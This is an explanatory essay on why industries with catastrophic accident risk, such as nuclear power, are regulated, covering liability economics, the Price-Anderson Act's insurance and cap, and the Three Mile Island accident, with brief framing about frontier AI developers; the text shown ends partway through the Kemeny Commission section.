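# How industries with catastrophic accidents came under regulation: nuclear power, airlines, oil shipping and the question for AI

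## Why one very large accident can escape market punishment

In a small number of industries, one accident can do more damage than the firm that caused it could pay for. The usual examples are nuclear power, commercial aviation, oil shipping and oil drilling, and governments impose licences, insurance requirements, special liability rules or reporting duties on them that a furniture maker does not face. The same may be true of companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring such companies, notes that both the AI industry and legislators in several American states have acknowledged that catastrophic harm is possible.

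Market discipline and regulation both push firms towards safety. Market discipline comes from customers, investors, insurers and damage claims after a failure, while regulation sets public rules that apply beforehand. For most businesses, market discipline provides much of this pressure, but it has limits.

### What market discipline needs

Customers can punish a firm by leaving it, but only if they notice the failure, trace it to the right firm and have somewhere else to go. Many of the people a disaster harms were never customers, such as households downwind of a reactor or fishing villages near a wrecked tanker. Investors can punish a firm by selling their shares or charging more for capital, but company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. Once a loss exceeds the firm's value, a larger loss costs shareholders nothing more. Courts can award damages, but only if the victims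 can prove who harmed them and the defendant still has money.

Insurers punish risky companies by raising premiums or refusing to sell them cover, but they need a record of claims to do this, and rare disasters produce hardly any. Suppose a careless plant has a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careful plant has half that. The careless plant has about an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without a disaster, and the careful plant about a 90% chance, so twenty years without a disaster is almost no evidence of which kind a plant is. Fifty plants of the same kind would provide much clearer evidence over the same period, but there would be roughly ten disasters if they were all careless and five if they were all careful.

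Market discipline requires that people can see failures, that the firm survives to be punished, and that there are enough accidents to learn from. A steady run of small accidents meets all three conditions. One enormous accident is visible, but it may bankrupt the firm, and the lesson comes too late.

### When damages deter enough

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the economic case for leaving safety to the courts. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so it bears this whole total. The level of care that minimises the firm's costs therefore also minimises society's total, and the court has to measure only the harm.

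Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if its care fell below a standard. The firm again does best by meeting the standard, but the court must first work out what the standard should be. A firm that meets it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much of the activity to undertake.

Both results assume that the firm can pay h and that somebody sues it. The earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), examines what happens when such assumptions fail. It gives four considerations for choosing between damages and safety rules. Knowledge often favours damages, because a firm that understands its own risks better than any official can choose its own precautions. Administrative cost also tends to favour damages, because courts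 act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must visit careful and careless firms alike. But a firm may be unable to pay for the harm, or may never be sued because the victims are scattered or the cause is hard to prove. Damages then deter less, and rules applied in advance work better.

Shavell thought actual practice was broadly sensible by this standard, since courts handle ordinary accidents while regulation directly constrains activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. This judgment about the general pattern doesn't establish that lawmakers regulated any particular industry for these reasons. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), treats the two tools as complements, because liability partly makes up for regulators' ignorance and regulation partly makes up for firms' inability to pay.

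*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, also prefers regulation when firms are too poor to pay, but it prefers the courts for very improbable events, because writing and enforcing regulations is slow and expensive. A reactor meltdown is very improbable, which favors the courts, but the damage would be far beyond the operator's means, which favors regulation. Inability to pay seems to matter more here, because even a court that is cheap to run achieves little against a defendant with no money left.

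### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay in full the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

In the notation above, a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h. It stops spending on care when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still reduce expected harm by more than a dollar, so it spends less than society would want. In Shavell's model, care under strict liability falls as assets fall, and below some level of assets the firm takes none.

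Because of this shortfall, a firm may run a dangerous activity with too little care, and it may also take up one that it should have left alone. Shavell's example of the second error is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A firm with fewer assets than the harm it could cause usually won't buy insurance either. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the model, firms that are neutral about risk buy no cover while their assets are below the possible harm, and cautious firms buy none below a certain level of wealth. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. Shavell finds that compulsory cover leads a firm to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful it is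 and price accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured firm has nothing of its own at stake and takes less care than it would uninsured.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would cut expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, which is worth more to society than the safeguard costs. But the firm can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million a year to $50 million. That saving is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the firm declines it.

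Suppose the law requires the firm to hold $50 billion of insurance, and insurers charge a premium equal to the claims they expect to pay. Without the safeguard, the premium is $500 million a year. If insurers can verify the safeguard and reprice, the premium falls to $250 million, and that saving alone justifies buying the safeguard. If the premium stays the same either way, the firm saves nothing on insurance. The table also includes the $50 million the firm saves on its own assets, because a $100 billion accident would exceed the cover and still wipe them out.

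| Insurance the firm must hold | Yearly saving on premium | Yearly saving on own assets | Buys the $200 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $50 million | No |
| $50 billion, premium tracks risk | $250 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $50 billion, flat premium | $0 | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion, premium tracks risk | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion, flat premium | $0 | $0 | No |

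In the last row, the firm's insurance covers the whole loss, so victims would be fully compensated, but the firm has less reason to be careful than when it had no insurance. In a similar example from Shavell, a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk.

The $20 billion row is there because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover fully or mostly. In this example, the firm needs at least $30 billion of risk-priced cover before the safeguard pays for itself. If insurers can't supply that much, even well-priced compulsory insurance fails, and somebody has to order the safeguard directly.

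The same firm shows how a company can take up an activity it shouldn't. Suppose it earns $400 million a year before accident costs. Without insurance, its owners expect to lose $100 million a year to accidents, so they stay in business, even though everyone else expects to lose $900 million. With $50 billion of insurance priced to its risk, the safeguard, the premium and the remaining risk to the firm's own assets would together cost it $500 million a year. That is more than it earns, so it would close, and on these numbers it should.

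A negligence rule would help somewhat. If a court would find the firm careless for lacking the safeguard, buying it removes the whole liability instead of half. An uninsured firm would therefore need to be worth about $20 billion to gain from buying it under negligence, compared with about $40 billion under strict liability. A firm worth $10 billion would not buy it under either rule. In Shavell's model, too, a firm needs less wealth to take precautions under negligence than under strict liability. Richard MacMinn's later paper *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses this for precautions that cost money, so the result depends on how the model is set up.

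### The legal instruments, and the two jobs they do

Strict liability determines when a firm owes damages. The other instruments change how much it owes, whether it can pay, or whether it may operate.

A liability cap is the most the law can make a firm pay for one accident. Channelling directs all claims, or their cost, to one party, usually the operator, so victims need not also pursue designers and suppliers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the nuclear industry to propose rules for AI, argues that channelling reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to an industry. Compulsory cover is insurance, or other proof of ability to pay, that a firm must have before it may operate.

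A licence is official permission to operate, which an authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. The power to refuse matters because, as Shavell points out, an ordinary safety standard lets a firm carry on a harmful activity as long as it complies. A reporting duty requires a firm to tell a public body about its accidents, and often about near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but did little or no harm. This helps with the shortage of evidence described earlier, because near misses add to the record without causing deaths.

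Compensating victims and preventing accidents are separate aims, and a rule can achieve either without the other. For example, a public fund may pay every victim in full without preventing any accidents, while an order to shut a plant prevents accidents there but compensates nobody. In the worked example, $50 billion of cover at a flat premium pays victims five times what the firm could have paid but leaves the firm's conduct unchanged. Shavell concludes that where compulsory insurance would make firms careless, it may be better to have potential victims insure themselves and to try to prevent accidents by other means.

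A liability cap favors careless firms if it is set below what they could pay. But a firm's assets already limit what it can lose, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* observes, so a cap set well above those assets and combined with compulsory insurance can leave more at stake than unlimited liability did. Whether this improves safety depends on whether the premium reflects each firm's risk. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act has capped nuclear liability since 1957. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that the Act, as it stood in 2016, also pooled all operators' risks under the cap, which left no operator a reason to consider the hazards of its own plant. Such pooling has the same effect as a flat premium.

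Requirements to hold assets or insurance also keep some firms from taking part in an activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, treats this as a benefit when the activity does more harm than good and as a drawback when the requirement shuts out a poor but careful firm.

### The claim to test against the record

These arguments suggest that industries moved from market discipline to regulation because single losses outgrew the firms that caused them. That history is plausible, but it could be wrong even if the economics is right. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer offer a different explanation for why regulation is so common when courts could do much of its work. Courts make mistakes, and fear of a mistaken verdict can stop firms from doing things that benefit society more than they benefit the firm. Safety standards set in advance,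 with compliance as a full or partial defence in court, reduce that fear. In an earlier version of their paper, they treat the judgment-proof argument as applying particularly to small firms, which would make it an odd explanation for the regulation of large airlines and oil companies.

Even a large firm can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes, if the harm it causes is large enough relative to its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem in start-ups selling automated legal help, where a single systematic error could reach thousands of users. A utility with billions in assets would be in a similar position after a meltdown. Large firms whose accidents are moderate are less likely to be judgment-proof, so the small operators of Texas oil and gas wells are a better place to look for the effect than the major oil companies.

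If the rules came because losses had grown too large for firms to pay, they should have followed such a loss, or at least a credible estimate of one, and victims, officials or insurers should have demanded them. If they came instead because the industry feared lawsuits, the industry itself should have asked for them. For each case, we therefore need to know what discipline existed before the rules, which loss exceeded it, who asked for the new rules, and what evidence shows that they worked.

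## The Price-Anderson Act: licensed reactors with capped liability

Civilian nuclear power in the United States has never relied on markets alone for safety. Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private firms build and run reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that had run the monopoly. According to an early siting document in the archive of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licensing staff and an advisory committee on reactor safety reviewed the design and proposed location, including the consequences of possible accidents, before the commission approved or refused. The document acknowledges that nobody could yet put reliable numbers on the chance of a failure.

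Reactor licensing grew out of government ownership of a military technology, not a failure of market discipline, and it was in force before any commercial plant had opened. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left open who would pay after an accident.

### A worst case that nobody would insure

In March 1957 the AEC published a study of that question, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. It considered a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the reactor would have generated 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, which is small by later standards, and WASH-740 placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed.

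The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the estimated harm at up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. An update in the mid-1960s raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion, mainly because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

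If the one-in-a-million estimate was right, the expected property loss was $7,000 a year for each reactor, which any utility could have paid. But insurers had no claims record to check the estimate against, and they had to be able to pay if it was wrong. In 1956 a group of them formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, according to a draft report to Congress that the NRC's chairman, Hanson, approved in his *Response Sheet* (2021). A consultancy wrote the draft with help from the nuclear insurers, so it is a good source for the Act's terms but probably overstates its merits.

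The $60 million would have paid less than 1% of the property damage estimated in WASH-740. Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability, and Francis McCune of General Electric testified to this in 1957. These warnings were believable, even though they were easy to make and the firms stood to gain from them, because a company that supplied one faulty part could have lost everything it owned. The industry has made the same argument at later renewals of the law.

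The liability rules followed an estimate of a huge loss, and the firms that feared being sued for it asked for them. Both explanations in the previous section, losses too large for firms to pay and industry's fear of the courts, fit this part of the history, but neither explains why reactors had to be licensed.

### What Congress enacted, and how it changed

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell on reasonable terms, which was then $60 million. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the act capped liability for one accident at the total, $560 million. The cap was 8% of the property damage estimated in WASH-740.

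The Act also channels claims to the operator, whose policy covers anyone who might be liable for the accident except the federal government. Without this arrangement, every supplier would want its own policy, and insurers would have to split a limited amount of money among those policies instead of putting it all into the operator's.

In the 1950s and 1960s, many states still required accident victims to prove carelessness. In 1966 Congress removed most of this burden for any release that the commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe one. Operators and insurers then give up most of their usual defences, and a claimant has to prove only the injury or damage, the amount of the loss, and the release as its cause. This amounts to strict liability for severe accidents. The 1966 amendment also gave people up to ten years to discover an injury. Congress later extended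 this to twenty years and removed the limit in 1988, though claimants must sue within three years of learning of an injury and its cause.

The largest change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. Owners of large reactors now had to promise to pay a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor if an accident anywhere in the country cost more than private insurance covered. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. The premiums could then provide $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance matched the $560 million liability cap, so federal indemnity for large reactors fell to zero.

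This helped taxpayers but not victims. The cap had stayed at $560 million for 25 years while reactors grew larger. According to the draft Hanson approved, inflation had reduced its value in 2019 dollars from about $5 billion when Congress chose it to about $1.5 billion by 1982, a loss of about 70%. From then on, the cap rose by $5 million with each new reactor. Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and the NRC now adjusts it for inflation every five years.

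| Year | Private insurance per site | Most each reactor can owe | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | – | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | – | $560 million |
| 2020 | $450 million | $137.6 million | – | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $165.9 million | – | $16.3 billion |

The last two rows include a 5% surcharge that owners pay if the ordinary premiums run out. The 2025 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act*, updated in February 2025. In July 2025 the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* put the total at "more than $16 billion" for the same 95 reactors. One of these, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, no longer runs but still belongs to the scheme. Because the cap depends on the number of reactors, it falls by about $166 million whenever one leaves.

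Congress must renew the Act periodically for it to cover new reactors. In 2021 the NRC recommended an extension of only ten years, half the usual length, because it expected new kinds of reactor (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to the end of 2065.

### Three losses

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Today, the $500 million policy at the plant where the accident happened would cover a loss of that size, and other owners would pay nothing.

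A $5 billion loss would use up that policy and leave $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each of 95 reactors. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the money would take two years. Once payments pass 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding which claims to pay first.

If an accident caused $200 billion in damage, roughly the NRC's figure for Fukushima in 2011, licensees would owe the maximum of $165.9 million per reactor. Together with the private policy, this would raise $16.3 billion, about 8% of the damage, and if licensees paid at the yearly limit, the last of it would arrive more than six years later. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $184 billion. Since 1975 the law has committed Congress to review any accident that exceeds the cap and take whatever action it considers necessary,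 but it doesn't specify a source for the money.

| Loss | Private policy pays | Each of 95 reactors pays | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | – | – |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | – |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $184 billion |

A loss of $200 billion may be too high an estimate for an American plant. When operators applied to renew their licences, their estimates of the off-site cost of the most extreme accident they had modelled ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion. The scheme would cover a $6 billion loss in full but less than a third of a $57 billion loss.

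Property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because the Act is supposed to deal with them. Homeowners near a reactor therefore can't buy this protection themselves, so Shavell's suggestion that potential victims might insure themselves where compulsory insurance makes firms careless can't work here. For losses above the cap, these households depend on a future vote in Congress.

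### How the insurers inspect and price a plant

The pool that formed in 1956, now American Nuclear Insurers, is the only seller of this cover in the United States. In 2019 it had 23 member companies, which share the premiums and claims. They kept about two-thirds of the risk under each policy and passed the rest to other insurers, mostly to a mutual company that belongs to the reactor owners.

The pool employs its own engineers and health physicists. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, they inspect reactors, evaluate particular subjects more closely, review operating events and check planned changes to plants, among other things. They also look at new designs. In *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, the host Kate Fowler says this engineering review quietly determines whether new projects go ahead.

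The pool can also refuse coverage. Palaia (2021), the pool's head of underwriting, wrote that it was unlikely to insure existing Energy Department sites because decades of contamination would make it hard to separate new damage from old. A large commercial reactor must have coverage and there is only one seller, so a refusal could in principle keep a plant from operating.

The pool has much less influence through its prices. Its underwriters consider the reactor's type, use, size, containment and operating history, including releases and performance under regulation, as well as the population and property values nearby. Size and location usually matter most. Careful operators get a credit and poor ones pay a surcharge, but the amounts are small. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Even a 50% surcharge would add only $550,000 a year, so avoiding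 it could not justify a safeguard costing several million.

The pool also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years, and refunds whatever the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it refunded 92% of the reserve premiums paid in 2008. The reserve helps insurers build up funds against a rare loss, but an operator's refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so running one plant more carefully barely changes it.

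The price of cover beyond the first $500 million doesn't depend on risk. In 2019 owners paid a flat annual fee of $30,000 per reactor towards running the retrospective scheme. After an accident, all owners of large reactors owe the same amount per reactor, however well they ran their own. Insurers therefore price only about 3% of the total cover by risk, so American nuclear liability is mostly flat-premium insurance, as in the earlier worked example.

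The pool's claims history can't show whether its inspections prevent accidents. From 1957 to 2018 the pool paid about $522 million for 243 alleged incidents, none of which came close to using up a policy. The inspections could explain that record, but so could severe accidents being rare without them.

### Does the cap make plants less safe?

In the 1970s, an environmental group, a labour union and people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued, arguing that the cap was unconstitutional. To establish that the Act harmed them, they had to show that the plants would probably not be built without it, so they relied on the industry's warnings to Congress. A federal district court ruled for them in 1977, partly because it thought the cap encouraged carelessness.

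In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed this decision. Chief Justice Burger wrote that safety depended on licensing, which the cap left untouched, and that a utility would suffer heavily from an accident at its own plant and might go bankrupt. The Court also considered an assured fund and Congress's promise to act a fair replacement for the uncertain right to sue. It was asking whether Congress had acted rationally, which is an easy test to pass, and it did not find that plants were as safe with the cap as without it.

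Defenders of the Act usually argue that its liability cap does not make operators careless, because insolvency already limits liability, so a cap of $16.3 billion does not reduce what a utility worth $5 billion could lose. Japan sets no limit on its operators' liability, and its government still had to provide money after Fukushima. On this view, the Act gives victims a fund they would not otherwise have and does not weaken deterrence.

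This is persuasive for a $200 billion loss but not for a $5 billion one. Suppose a utility worth $10 billion causes $5 billion of damage off site. Under ordinary strict liability, it would owe all of it. Under the Act, its insurers pay $500 million, and it pays $47 million for the reactor that failed, the same as each of the other 94 reactors in the scheme. The loss is far below the cap, so the cap has no effect. The sharing among owners protects the utility, which is the objection Legal Planet raised. Sharing does give every owner a stake in how the others run their plants, but that only helps if owners can see what the others are doing and can put pressure on them.

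The insolvency argument is also weaker for manufacturers. General Electric was one of the largest companies in the country in 1957 and could have paid far more than a typical utility. The Act protects the company even if a flaw in its reactor design causes the accident.

Even so, an owner whose reactor melts down loses the reactor and its income, and the $1.06 billion of on-site insurance that the NRC requires is meant for stabilising and cleaning up the site. Owners therefore have a strong reason to prevent core damage, but much less reason to spend money on limiting the harm that follows. A stronger containment building or a site further from a city protects the neighbours but does little for an owner whose reactor is already ruined. If the Act weakens safety anywhere, it is probably in these precautions, which are the ones a regulator most needs to require.

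Economists have tried to measure what the cap is worth to the industry. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for the private layer to the much larger losses above it. They estimated a subsidy of about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after the 1988 amendments. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in this calculation, reducing the estimates to about $13 million and $2 million. A 2008 Congressional Budget Office study of nuclear power put the subsidy at about $600,000, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

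The estimates differ so much because no one knows the probability of an accident that would exceed the cap. Take the $184 billion that a $200 billion accident would leave unpaid. The expected cost per reactor per year depends on the odds:

| Chance per reactor per year | Expected loss above the cap |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $184,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $18 million |

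The first row uses the odds from the AEC's 1950s poll of experts. Published estimates for the period since 1988 mostly fall between the first row and the last, so whether the subsidy looks trivial or large depends on whether the reader trusts the low odds. The expected loss also limits how much deterrence the cap can remove, because no safeguard could save an owner more than that amount. At odds of one in a million, the cap hardly matters to safety, but at one in ten thousand it could remove the reason for a safeguard costing several million dollars a year.

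### Changes to licensing in 2025 and 2026

If the Supreme Court was right that safety depends on licensing, changes to licensing matter more than changes to the cap. Congress began changing licensing in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to decide on applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for existing ones within a year. The order also directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with proposed rules due by February 2026 and final ones by November 2026, and set a goal of roughly quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. A companion order directed the Energy Department to approve some test reactors itself and aimed to have three running by July 4, 2026.

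The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the commissioner who had chaired the NRC when it reviewed the Price-Anderson Act in 2021. When federal funding later lapsed, the NRC stopped normal operations but kept working on the tasks in the order, according to a notice it posted above the published review (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*).

Supporters of the changes argue that slow reviews make reactors more expensive, since developers pay interest and NRC fees while they wait, and that delay also harms people because coal and gas plants keep running in the meantime. They can also cite the safety record. In 2019, NRC inspectors documented 422 findings, more than 99% of which were of very low significance. A separate NRC programme tracks events that could have led to core damage. By 2020, events in six of its eight categories had declined over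 ten years, and the other two categories were flat.

Critics reply that this record comes from familiar reactors under the old rules, so it is weak evidence about new designs under new ones. They worry that a fixed deadline will push reviewers to approve incomplete applications, and that commissioners who can be dismissed will find it harder to refuse. A deadline need not have this effect if the NRC is willing to reject an application that is still incomplete when time runs out. It is hard to know in advance whether the NRC would do so, and the dismissal of a commissioner doesn't make it more likely.

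The dispute over radiation limits is easier to check against evidence. The order directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that any dose of radiation adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Proponents of a change think this makes operators spend heavily on reducing tiny doses that may do no harm. But according to the draft that Hanson approved, most of the newer epidemiological research supports the assumption, though not conclusively. One study pooled data on more than 300,000 nuclear workers in Britain, France and the United States, and found raised risks of leukaemia and other cancers even among those with low doses.

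Insurers could catch some of what a faster review misses, because they do their own engineering assessments. But they have at most $500 million at stake at any one site, and much less for small reactors. Reactors under 100 megawatts of electricity pay no retrospective premiums. The private insurance they must carry depends on their size and the population nearby, and the federal government pays for damages beyond that, up to the cap. The NRC approved NuScale's 77-megawatt design in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six of these reactors would need no more than $74 million of private insurance. The government would pay up to another $486 million, and liability would be capped at $560 million, the amount Congress chose in 1957.

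## Two reactor accidents: Three Mile Island and Fukushima

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan melted in March 2011. American law capped what the owner could owe the public, while Japanese law set no cap. If the threat of damages makes reactor owners careful, the Japanese company had much more reason to be careful than the American one. Two accidents at different kinds of plant, under different regulators, can't settle whether it was more careful, but they do show how much each owner could lose under the law and who paid in the end.

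### A stuck valve and an ignored warning

The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4 a.m. on March 28, when a pump that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. With nothing carrying heat away from the reactor, its pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Meanwhile the fuel kept producing heat, as nuclear fuel does long after shutdown.

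The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reconstructed what the operators saw. A light on the panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but they thought it meant the valve had closed. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But one gauge suggested that the system was filling up completely, which the operators had learned to prevent, so they cut the flow to under 100 gallons. The core was partly uncovered and overheated. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

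The building around the reactor held almost all of the radioactivity. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the cooling system. One projection was 0.7 extra cancer deaths in total among the two million people living within 50 miles, too few to detect. The commission judged that the main harm to health was mental distress, which was severe but brief.

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same kind of valve stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency pumps, but their reactor was running at only 9% power, and they closed a backup valve after about twenty minutes, so nobody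 was harmed.

Several people understood how serious this near miss was. Thirteen months before the Pennsylvania accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another reactor owner, analysed the misleading gauge and sent his work to the manufacturer and the NRC. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978. An NRC inspector pressed the matter inside the agency for about five months without result, then went over his superiors' heads and met two commissioners a week before the accident. No utility received a warning, though the NRC published a notice about the Ohio event that filed it under valve malfunctions and left out that the operators had interfered with the pumps.

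Reporting was therefore required, and the near miss did produce reports, but nobody had the job of reading them together and following them up. The Kemeny Commission added that utilities and manufacturers often had a strong financial reason not to look closely at their own incidents, because a finding could bring stricter rules and it was unclear which of them would have to pay.

### The bill

Off-site claims were the smallest part of the cost. Private insurers provided $140 million of cover, and claims and legal costs eventually used about half of it. According to the NRC, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, asked them to return what they didn't spend, and got several thousand dollars back. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. A judge dismissed more than 2,000 remaining lawsuits in 1996, and the last of the litigation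 ended in 2003.

| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and legal costs | $71 million | Liability insurers |
| Clean-up of the site | $973 million | The owner and its customers, property insurers, other utilities, governments |
| Replacement electricity (1979 estimate) | $678 million to $1.13 billion | Mostly customers |

The clean-up figure comes from *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) and agrees with the rounder figure of $1 billion over fourteen years in *Guilty plea in Three Mile Island Disaster*. The estimate for replacement electricity assumed that the reactor would restart by 1985. It never did, so the true cost was probably higher.

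These losses nearly bankrupted the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU). According to *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, GPU cut its quarterly dividend and told shareholders on May 9, 1979, six weeks after the accident, that it faced bankruptcy unless governments helped with the costs. It stopped paying dividends in 1980 and didn't resume until 1987. GPU had $300 million of property insurance, the most then on sale, but this was less than a third of the clean-up bill. In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, proposed splitting the unpaid part among GPU, its insurers, other utilities, the federal government and two states, and the clean-up went ahead broadly on those terms.

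GPU recovered little from anyone else. It sued Babcock & Wilcox for $4 billion, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reported a settlement of up to $37 million in rebates on future purchases, less than 1% of the claim. It also sued the federal government over the NRC's failure to pass on the Davis-Besse warning, and lost. In 1984 the subsidiary that ran the plant pleaded guilty to one criminal count concerning leak tests, paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million into a fund for local emergency planning. The NRC's refusal to let the undamaged reactor next door restart until 1985 probably hurt GPU far more than any of these court cases did.

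The cap on liability had no effect on the outcome because the claims were far below it. GPU suffered heavily, as the Supreme Court had predicted a year earlier that a utility would. But cleaning up its own site cost enough to threaten its survival, so if the containment building had failed, GPU would have had very little left to compensate its neighbours.

### Investors punished the whole industry

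The damage to share prices spread well beyond GPU. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) is an event study of the daily returns of American utilities. It estimates how each share would have moved with the rest of the market and attributes any difference from the actual return to the accident. According to the summary in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster* (Ferstl, 2012), it found significant losses, largest for companies that had nuclear plants or planned to build them. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) likewise describes a "dramatic impact" on GPU's shares and on returns throughout the electric utility industry.

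Investors may have concluded that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought, or they may have expected regulators to tighten the rules and delay new plants, as regulators then did. It is hard to tell from share prices which explanation is right. Either way, well-run utilities in other states lost market value because of a stuck valve in Pennsylvania. This kind of market discipline gives a company little reason to improve its own plant, since it will lose value after another company's accident anyway, but a strong reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants.

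### What the Kemeny Commission wanted

The commission expected to find equipment problems but found mostly human ones. Operators had poor training and confusing procedures. The control room had hundreds of alarms, some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and no display showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. Engineers had studied in detail what would happen if a very large pipe suddenly broke, because they assumed that a plant that could survive such a break could survive any smaller one. But small leaks were much more likely, and they developed slowly enough for operators to make them worse.

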